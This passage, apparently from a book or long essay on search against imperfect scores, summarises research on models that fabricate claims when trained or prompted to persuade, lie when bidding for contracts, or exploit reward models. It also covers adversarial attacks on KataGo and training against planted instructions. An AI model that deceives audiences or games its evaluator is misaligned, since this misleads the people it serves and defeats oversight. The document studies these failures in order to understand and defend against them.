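A military plan could harm civilians even if it works as intended. If the score counts targets destroyed and ignores the people nearby, the search won't favor plans that spare them. The choice of score also matters in weapon design, where reversing a single score can turn a search for medicines into a search for poisons. Commanders can include expected civilian deaths in the score, and the laws of war oblige them to consider such deaths, but the estimate is only as good as their information about who is near the target.

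Payne's games suggest that scoring does not fully determine how models play. GPT-5.2 repeatedly limited its nuclear strikes to military targets, although the rules gave it no reward for doing so. Under the same rules, Gemini threatened to attack population centres. The games were simulated, so this difference is only weak evidence of what models would recommend when lives were at stake.

### Defence and deterrence

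Drexler thinks AI could also provide a way out of the security dilemma. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he predicts that advanced AI will greatly expand what a country can design, build and deploy. Rivals could then agree to deploy defensive systems on a huge scale and use new inspection methods to confirm that the systems were defensive. He argues that enough defensive weapons could overwhelm a limited number of offensive ones, even without being naturally stronger, provided that inspection prevents anyone from secretly building more offensive weapons.

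In the first-strike example, suppose that with such defences a side loses 40 instead of 100 if it is struck, and still loses 20 if it strikes first. Striking first then looks better than waiting only when the chance of an enemy attack is above 50%, so both sides could wait through a much worse scare.

*Coercive Cooperation* puts figures on the larger choice between defence and domination. If both powers pursue defence, each gains 95. If only one seeks domination, it gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each gambles on gaining 100 or losing 100. A country would need a better than 97.5% chance of winning for that gamble to average more than the 95 from cooperation. Drexler argues that no country can be that confident, because nobody can predict how AI will develop or what weapons a rival will invent.

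The main objection to his plan is that one side could cheat. By these figures, once one side has committed itself to defence, the other can gain 100 instead of 95 by cheating. This temptation is small, since a 5% chance of discovery is enough to cancel it out if discovery leads to a race with even odds, which is worth 0 on average. But the side that trusted the cheat loses 100, so it will demand inspections with a much higher chance of discovery before it gives up its own weapons. Neither the inspection methods nor the mass-produced defences exist yet, and a rival could mistake the early stages of a huge military build-up for preparations to attack. Drexler acknowledges that trust is lacking and that military institutions are built around winning. For now, he recommends contingency plans rather than an immediate change of policy.

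*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers already face something like nuclear deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with secret cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would gain much by trying. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities.

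The main objection to this kind of deterrence is that each side must be able to see how far the other has got. Satellites can photograph a missile field, but they can't show what an AI model can do. A state that underestimates a rival will act too late, and one that overestimates a rival may bomb a data centre over a false alarm and start the war it hoped to deter. The threat also works better against a single large training project than against search. A country with a finished model can search harder for military plans by running more copies of it in ordinary data centres, so its rivals have no obvious moment to object and no single building to attack.

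## Customers, voters and rules as targets

A general can win by destroying the enemy's missiles, but a shop usually has to win over the customers it shares with its rivals, just as a political candidate has to win over voters. Those people's choices determine how well each message scores, so a seller who searches for the best-scoring message is searching for whatever persuades customers, including messages that work only because customers are mistaken about something. If customers tend to believe a certain false claim, messages containing it will score well, even if the seller bears them no ill will.

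This can happen without anyone intending to lie. Suppose 5% of the drafts from the tenant's language model contain an invented flattering detail, such as a reference from a landlord who doesn't exist. The agency reading her application can't check the detail, which raises a letter's score by one standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two drafts contains an invention 7.5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of fifty contains one 27% of the time. The tenant may not notice the invention in the letter she sends.

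### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this happens when developers train models on an audience's choices. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

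Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. Each audience member commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also teaches it to predict the audience's comments, which may help it learn what parts of a message worked. Each model was trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on another 1,024. GPT-4o compared the test messages with their source material and flagged problems such as invented product features.

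El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, while disinformation rose by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above 50% in head-to-head contests with the untrained model, so a 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative changes, which can look large when the starting rate is small. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

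The sales and election figures also combine results from different training runs. This table puts each gain next to the harm from the same run:

| Task, model and training method | Wins against untrained model | False messages before | False messages after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
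| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The evidence for the sales result is weak. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged 26 pitches both before training and after text feedback. The whole 14% rise comes from the other check, in which the count went from 18 to 28. The evidence that Qwen produced more disinformation is much stronger, because the results were nearly the same in all three checks. But Llama gained engagement on social media while producing less disinformation, so a model can become more popular and still be as truthful as before.

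Across all tasks, models and methods, the rate of problem messages rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles of age, income and education, the rate rose in only 13 of 20, and election disinformation did not change on average. Misrepresentation in sales messages and populism in election messages rose with both audiences. But populism is a doubtful measure of harm, because a populist statement can be sincere and true.

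A simulated audience's preferences might differ from people's, for example by favoring text that resembles its own. El and Zou checked this for sales by asking people which of two product descriptions made them more likely to buy. The participants picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that the simulation captures which pitch sounds better, but the participants were not actually buying the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the source mentioned no silicone, and a real buyer who received something else could return it and leave a bad review.

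### Bidders and prosecutors

A model can also adapt to an audience without training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder was given its own abilities, costs and schedule, but the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o also served as an auditor that could compare the claims with the truth. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its strategy once.

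Bidders won far more contracts with the rewritten strategies, although their abilities had not changed. With no instruction either way about deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and its share of turns containing a false claim rose from 52% to 68%.

Extra lying probably explains only part of this success. Before they revised anything, the bidders already told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. GPT-5's false claims rose only from 3.46 to 3.92 per session, while its wins increased eightfold. When Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed the original GPT-5 to deceive, it did so in 78% of its turns but still won only 8% of contracts. The rewritten strategies may have helped the bidders more by improving their choice of claims, true and false, than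 by making them lie more.

Ying and colleagues also told some bidders to favour honesty when they revised. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but about 40% of its turns still contained deception. It also made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after an unguided revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of falsehoods. The wins therefore don't show how well a fully honest bidder would compete.

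Strategies guided towards deception transferred best to new contracts. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with such strategies, whereas Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67% of the time. This may be because a false promise of faster delivery appeals to any client, while an honest pitch depends on the bidder's actual strengths.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave the persuader a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a larger model playing a juror to convict. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, regardless of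 how it did so.

An untrained Qwen3-8B raised a juror's probability from 10% to 47%. After training, the model raised it from 10% to about 96%. The number of fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a stubborn juror produced more falsehoods than training against a neutral one. The fabrication carried over to two tasks that the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

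Across 8,800 runs, the juror's belief tended to shift more when the prosecutor used logical argument, but also when it used misrepresentation, false evidence or direct pressure on the juror to change its mind. The reward did not depend on which method the prosecutor used, so training could strengthen whichever it discovered most easily.

The evidence conflicts on whether the models recognised that their claims were false. In the bidding experiment, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its private reflections on 80% of turns. But the Old Bailey prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, and did worse still when Wei and colleagues questioned them mid-trial. Some fabrications were therefore probably mistakes, and telling a model to be honest can't stop it from making a false claim that it takes to be true.

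Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. A prompt describing the honest and dishonest tactics reduced the dishonest ones by 6% in the smaller prosecutor and 14% in the larger. Starting with training on honest examples reduced them further, but the improvement faded once reinforcement learning rewarded belief alone. Some prosecutors noted in their reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them anyway. After extra training, the models could spot fabrications almost perfectly, but they used about as many dishonest tactics as before.

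Penalizing dishonest or coercive tactics worked best. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind that appeared in a trial. Since a juror who starts at 10% can move by at most 0.9, three kinds would cancel out even a perfect result. The penalty cut such tactics by more than half. Combined with honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, it cut them by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger.

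The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. With the penalty alone, training improved the shift in the juror's belief by about 27%, compared with roughly 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. The penalty reduced pressure and threats more than falsehoods, possibly because it counted the kinds of tactic used rather than each use. A prosecutor who had invented one piece of evidence could therefore invent five more without a larger penalty. A single AI model served as both juror and auditor, so the results might differ with another model in those roles.

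A company that trains its sales model with such a penalty may lose customers to a rival that does not. A model's supplier could avoid this problem by imposing the same limit on everyone who uses the model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job. They found no comparable limits on sales or social media.

### Against human persuaders

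Neither the client nor the juror in those experiments was a person, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

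The human persuaders had every reason to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. They included the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. These are the average shifts in opinion compared with the control group, the AI figure being the one that its leads over the human groups imply:

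| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still led them by 4.1 points in that experiment. Across the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

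The AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

More claims may persuade better because they are more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. The conversation itself would then be a search for that argument. If each claim had a 3% chance of being the right one, 12 claims would include it 31% of the time and 37 claims 68%. But Hackenburg and colleagues could not rule out that each claim adds a little persuasion, or that people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

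Greater persuasion did not consistently come with less accuracy. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. However, participants did little to reward accuracy. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). A seller searching for the most persuasive message would therefore learn little from such an audience about which claims were true.

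In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Such conversations might therefore help a campaign most just before polling day.

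Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. In an election, a rival with an equally persuasive AI could reply, and much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could then shift to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions the models will argue for. Campaigns also have to get voters to talk to an AI. The participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to an unsolicited message.

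### How competition could keep sellers honest

Customers who discover a lie can stop buying. Suppose a seller earns $10 on an honest sale and $16 on a sale that depends on a false claim, and a satisfied customer would buy ten times. An honest seller earns $100 from that customer. If the customer has a 50% chance of discovering each lie and leaves when she does, a seller who lies every time earns about $32 on average. If the chance is 5%, the lying seller earns about $128. In this example, honesty pays better when customers catch more than about 11% of the lies.

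Repeat dealing therefore works best for products whose quality soon becomes obvious, such as fresh fruit or software that crashes, and less well for medical advice, pensions and campaign promises, where the truth may take years to emerge. The bidding experiment left out repeat dealing almost entirely, because the client never learned what the winner could do. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture how reputations develop.

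Rivals can also expose each other. In one version of the bidding experiment, the bidders could question each other's statements over several rounds. Even without explicit permission to deceive, they told at least one falsehood in 80% to 92% of sessions, compared with 84% to 94% when they bid without any exchange. This is only weak evidence that rivals can't keep each other honest, because the bidders couldn't see each other's private records and so could point out inconsistencies but not prove a lie. A real competitor might buy the other firm's product and test it.

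*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that competing advisers can serve a user well even if each is biased. In an example adapted from the paper, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by two drug companies. The right drug is worth 10 to her and to both advisers. Company A's adviser also gains 4 when she prescribes drug A and loses 4 when she prescribes drug B, and company B's adviser has the opposite bias. The biases cancel, so the average of the advisers' payoffs equals the doctor's own.

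Suppose each drug is right for half of the patients, and the doctor listens to company A's adviser, which always recommends drug A. The doctor averages 5, A's adviser averages 9 and B's adviser averages 1. This arrangement can't last, because B's adviser would do better by switching to honest advice. The doctor would then listen to B's adviser instead and always prescribe the right drug, which would raise that adviser's average from 1 to 10.

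In general, let u be the user's benefit and U₁ to Uₖ the benefits of k advisers, each depending on what she does and on the true state of the world. The theorem requires a set of weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

differs from u by at most ε in every case. The user compares what each adviser would do for her and picks the best. The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, in which no adviser can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. It states that in every such equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε.

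The proof generalises the doctor's case. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user gets over 2ε less than a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. Any adviser could then win her over by offering what the perfectly aligned one would. In equilibrium none of them gains by doing this, so each does at least as well under the present arrangement, and so does their weighted average. But that average is within ε of the user's own benefit (apart from the constant) under both arrangements, so she can't be losing more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults all the advisers at once, but it needs an extra condition, which holds if a single adviser could teach her the best action.

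The theorem's guarantee fails when every adviser has the same bias. Suppose both advisers earn a fee whenever a patient takes any drug, and 60% of patients need one. If neither adviser reveals who needs a drug, the doctor's best choice is to prescribe one to everyone, and both advisers earn the fee every time. An adviser who told the doctor the truth would earn it only 60% of the time, so neither does, and the doctor prescribes drugs to the 40% of patients who don't need them. Social media platforms may be in a similar position, since all of them profit when users stay online longer.

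Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can come close to a person's values. In one test, they reworded a prompt 100 times to create 100 AI personas, and each judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of personas matched the judgments made with the original prompt far better than the best single persona. But rewording one prompt scatters the personas' judgments around the original ones, so their errors are likely to cancel. Mixtures also did better in a test that used language models' answers to opinion surveys, which is more relevant to models from different companies. Such models may still share a bias if they learned from similar data.

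The user also has to know how each adviser will behave before she chooses, and the adviser has to stick to that behaviour. A hospital could come close to this by testing several models on old cases whose outcomes it knows, then signing a contract for a fixed version. A voter reading campaign messages cannot run such a test, and the participants in Hackenburg's experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones. The theorem is therefore more reassuring for organisations that buy advice on checkable questions than for individuals who receive many sales pitches.

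### Rules as targets

The law can punish lies that customers can't catch. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, bans deceptive sales practices in the United States. But a seller can search for messages that mislead without breaking the law. In El and Zou's watch-case example, the untrained model did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, it advertised "high-quality materials", a claim too vague to disprove. A search that rewards sales and penalises only provable lies would tend to favour claims like this one.

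The security technologist Bruce Schneier applied this idea to law and finance in his essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as a clever exploitation that follows a system's rules but subverts their purpose at someone else's expense. On this view, loopholes in the tax code are like vulnerabilities in a computer program, and tax-avoidance schemes are like exploits. Accountants and lawyers already search for these loopholes. Schneier worries that an AI could search faster and across many countries' laws at once, and find schemes too complicated for a person to discover. Legislators might then need years to close loopholes that an AI found in days.

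Schneier expected financial systems to be early targets because their rules are precise and computers already process them. Manheim's Enron example and the high-speed trading races fit this pattern.

Laws are harder to search for loopholes because many are ambiguous, though Schneier regards this as a temporary defence. Suppose a city caps deposits at $1,000, and a landlord asks a language model for 200 ways to collect more. One suggestion is a $400 "cleaning reserve" that the tenant gets back if the flat is clean. The wording of the law may allow it, but a court may decide that the reserve is a deposit under another name. If each scheme has a 2% chance of surviving in court, about four of the 200 would work, but the landlord doesn't know which. To find out, the landlord would have to try them on tenants and risk a fine each time. Brown and colleagues found that it is also hard to pick out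 the few correct attempts in mathematics.

Language models may weaken this defence, because they can estimate how a person would read a vague rule. El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on Section 5, and GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones on 18 of 20 sales pitches. Twenty pitches are far too few to show that a model can predict how a court would rule, and a tax dispute is harder to judge than an advertisement. But a regulator could use such a model to screen millions of advertisements for illegal claims, and a seller could use it to pick the boldest pitch that would pass.

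Schneier's essay is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't measure how many loopholes a search would find. Schneier points out that lawmakers could run the same search on a bill before they pass it. Like software owners, they could then close a gap before anyone uses it. Repairs would be harder for lawmakers, though, because they have to win a vote, sometimes against the people who profit from the loophole.

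## When the search exploits its own judge

A landlord who wants to get round a cap on deposits can pay a lawyer to score 200 schemes instead of testing them in court. The scheme with the highest score is probably good, but the lawyer probably also overrated it, since either quality or a mistake in its favour can lift a scheme to the top. The landlord wants a scheme that will succeed in court, but the search ranks schemes only by the lawyer's scores.

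A short calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose each scheme's score is its true value plus an independent judging error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 10 schemes has an expected score of about 2.2. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the expected true value is about 1.1. For the top-scoring of 1,000 schemes, the expected score is about 4.6 and the expected true value is about 2.3.

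A landlord who takes the marks at face value therefore expects twice what he will get. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse. Searching 1,000 schemes instead of 10 still doubles the true value of his choice. That value would rise from 1.5 to 3.2 if the lawyer made no mistakes, and from 0.7 to 1.4 if the lawyer's errors were twice as large.

The true value keeps rising because a bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. A scheme of average quality needs an error of 4.6 to score 4.6, and an error that large occurs about once in 470,000 schemes. The value and the error both exceed 2.3 about once in 9,000 schemes. So when a scheme scores that high, it is more likely that the scheme is fairly good and the lawyer was fairly generous.

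### When one large mistake wins

Errors can follow a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed numbers is very large, one of them usually accounts for almost all of it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the average true value of outputs that score above a bar changes as the bar rises. If the judge's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the average falls back to that of an ordinary output, so an extremely demanding search achieves nothing. If the errors have a very light tail, as a bell curve does, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

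A single flaw in the judge can do similar damage. Suppose the lawyer has overlooked one clause of the law, and one scheme in 1,000 happens to benefit, scoring 10 points too high. These are the expected results:

| Schemes searched | True value without the flaw | True value with the flaw | Score with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
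| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 12.1 |

With 1,000 schemes, there is a 63% chance that the oversight causes at least one to be overrated, and an overrated scheme nearly always wins, even if it is ordinary. The landlord sees only the last column, which keeps improving. At 10,000 schemes, the winner's true value recovers slightly because the search can choose among about ten overrated schemes. If the errors were heavy-tailed, a longer search would keep finding bigger ones.

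Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, language models trained to score text as people would. Most of the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. A direct search for text that the larger model overrated reached a score of only about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for ordinary text. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too and don't prove it. Both models were also small.

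The independence of value and error is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think the two are probably related in practice. For example, an invented reference in a tenant's letter raises the mark the friend gives it while making the letter worse.

Developers often guard against a flawed judge by penalising a model during training for drifting from its original behaviour. This can fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. If a judge gives one worthless output a score of a million, a model that produces it once in 10,000 answers raises its average score by 100 while otherwise behaving as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average score can rise without limit in this way while the measured drift shrinks towards zero.

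### Measurements with learned judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. As selection by the trained models became stronger, the true score, given by the first model, rose and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists three other possible patterns, in which the true score rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls before it rises.

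For problems with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain which pattern to expect. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on which group scores better on average. With many, it depends on which group's scores are more spread out. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. When the scores follow bell curves, the turning point comes at roughly

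n* = e^((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the wrong answers. Say right answers lead by 1 point on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the turning point comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, the formula gives seven. The approximation is poor for such small numbers, but the comparison shows how much depends on a modest difference in spread.

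Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a math or programming problem with a language model. Adding candidates improved accuracy in some settings, but in others accuracy stalled or fell. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination makes accuracy fall as candidates are added. The answers came from a 2024 collection by Brown and colleagues, so with newer models accuracy may fall less often, or only after more candidates.

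Better training of the judge helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model, in place of human taste, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller models as judges on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each small judge to select among up to 8,192 answers to new questions, and recorded the highest true gain it reached.

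This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

Their mathematical model suggests a reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a judge with no other information can at best pick the best of those. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the quality of the best one rises only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Real judges can also generalise to answers they have never seen, which the model represents only crudely.

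An adaptive opponent makes the shortage of data worse, because the judge needs new comparisons each time the opponent changes.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes an extreme version of the same problem. People ask an AI system to design whole future worlds, which they then inspect and approve or reject. A malicious AI could offer them a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in parts that the inspectors will never examine. The suffering could go unnoticed because a world is far too complicated to inspect fully.

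Armstrong then removes the malicious AI from the thought experiment. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will find them even though nobody designed them to deceive.

He is more worried about marketing worlds, where everything serves to impress the inspector, even if nothing is hidden. Truly happy people don't spend their days proving it to a possible observer, so a world of puppets that constantly display happiness could score higher than a world of happy people.

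One objection is that good worlds may far outnumber deceptive ones. A siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery that conceals it, so it is more complex and harder to find by chance. Armstrong largely accepts this. He also thinks acceptable worlds outnumber both siren and marketing worlds, so a random choice among the acceptable ones would probably turn out well. But he expects marketing worlds to fill the top of the ranking, because a world built to be good scores lower than one built to look good.

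Suppose one world in 1,000 is good, and one in a million is deceptive but outscores every good one. Good worlds then outnumber deceptive ones by 1,000 to 1, so a random choice among the two kinds is almost always safe. But a search for the highest score picks a deceptive world whenever it finds one, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in a search of 1,000 worlds and a 63% chance in a search of a million. The objection therefore holds much better for short searches than for long ones. Armstrong guesses that a search might need a trillion worlds to find a good one, in which case short searches would be safe but would rarely find a good world.

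This is a thought experiment, and its conclusion depends on the judge's errors. If those errors followed a bell curve and were independent of value, the top-scoring world would also be the best on average. Nobody can search through whole worlds, but a reviewer who reads a tenth of a long computer program is in a similar position to Armstrong's inspectors, and a search might cover thousands of candidate programs.

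### A program that was sure it was winning

The judge in KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, is a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from each position. KataGo's look-ahead search favours moves that lead to positions with high estimates. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, the search chose highly rated moves, as designed. The network typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

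More look-ahead made KataGo only a little harder to beat. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. Examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both strong programs. A Go expert on the team also learned the trick from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

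KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

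| Defence | Positions the defender examines per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

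The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already encountered. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers. New attacks were still possible, and training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim. But the defence still helped, because that attacker almost always lost when its victim looked further ahead.

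Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human player can easily learn to avoid. The 91% result came from an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is self-play training, because playing only against an opponent that reasons the same way does little to make a program explore its blind spots.

The Go experiments therefore suggest that training a judge against certain opponents makes it reliable against them but much less reliable against new ones. They probably overstate what an ordinary search does to its own judge, because the attackers trained specifically to find KataGo's errors, whereas the tenant's fifty drafts were not written to fool her friend. But the results show that a judge can be far better than any human on average and still make errors that a targeted search can easily find.

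Language models have given more encouraging results. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained models against attackers that kept learning new ways to make them follow planted instructions. The models kept improving at resisting attacks on tests held out of training, and they became more robust than models trained against fixed attackers. Those tests are easier to pass than the one Tseng and colleagues set, in which a new attacker trains against the finished defender.

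### Planners that don't want to fool themselves

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a well-designed agent would not look for its evaluator's mistakes. Someone going to the shops considers perhaps three plans, built from habits that have worked before, rather than imagining every possible plan and choosing whichever looks best. An agent that could reflect on its own planning would foresee that the top-scoring plan of all possible plans would probably be one that fooled it. It would avoid choosing that way because a plan that fooled it would not get it what it wants.

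On this view, the trouble starts when designers give an agent the goal of earning a high rating. An agent whose goal is a high rating for producing diamonds has a use for a plan that only seems to produce them, while an agent whose goal is to produce diamonds does not.

The selection effect remains even when the searcher wants the right thing. The landlord does not want to overrate his schemes, yet on average half of the winning score is error. This is true even when an agent compares only three plans, where the highest-scoring plan has an expected score of 1.2 and an expected true value of 0.6.

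Turner's argument is stronger for large errors. If one plan in 1,000 has a badly inflated score, an agent that considers three plans per decision encounters one in only 0.3% of its decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, though, it has a 95% chance of encountering at least one. How much that matters depends on whether a single bad decision can do lasting harm.

Other researchers reply that people already plan in the way Turner describes and still fall for scams and cults. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have at least as many chances to go wrong. They add that some planners will search for inflated scores anyway because of how they work. In a common design, one part proposes actions, another predicts the results and a learned evaluator scores them. The planner then returns the highest-scoring plan, and nothing in it separates a good plan from an overrated one. The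 Stratego program Ataraxos had this problem when its search ran unrestrained.

Another reply is that an agent that avoids strong search could lose to a rival's agent that uses it. Turner answers that searching every plan wastes effort, because the agent then has to defend its judge against its own search. Both can be right, depending on the strength of the search. Searching harder helps rivals until their judge starts to fail, but the judge's scores keep rising after that. Turner's argument is a good reason to think designers could build agents without this weakness, but it does little to protect someone who generates 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

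### Outputs that nobody sees through

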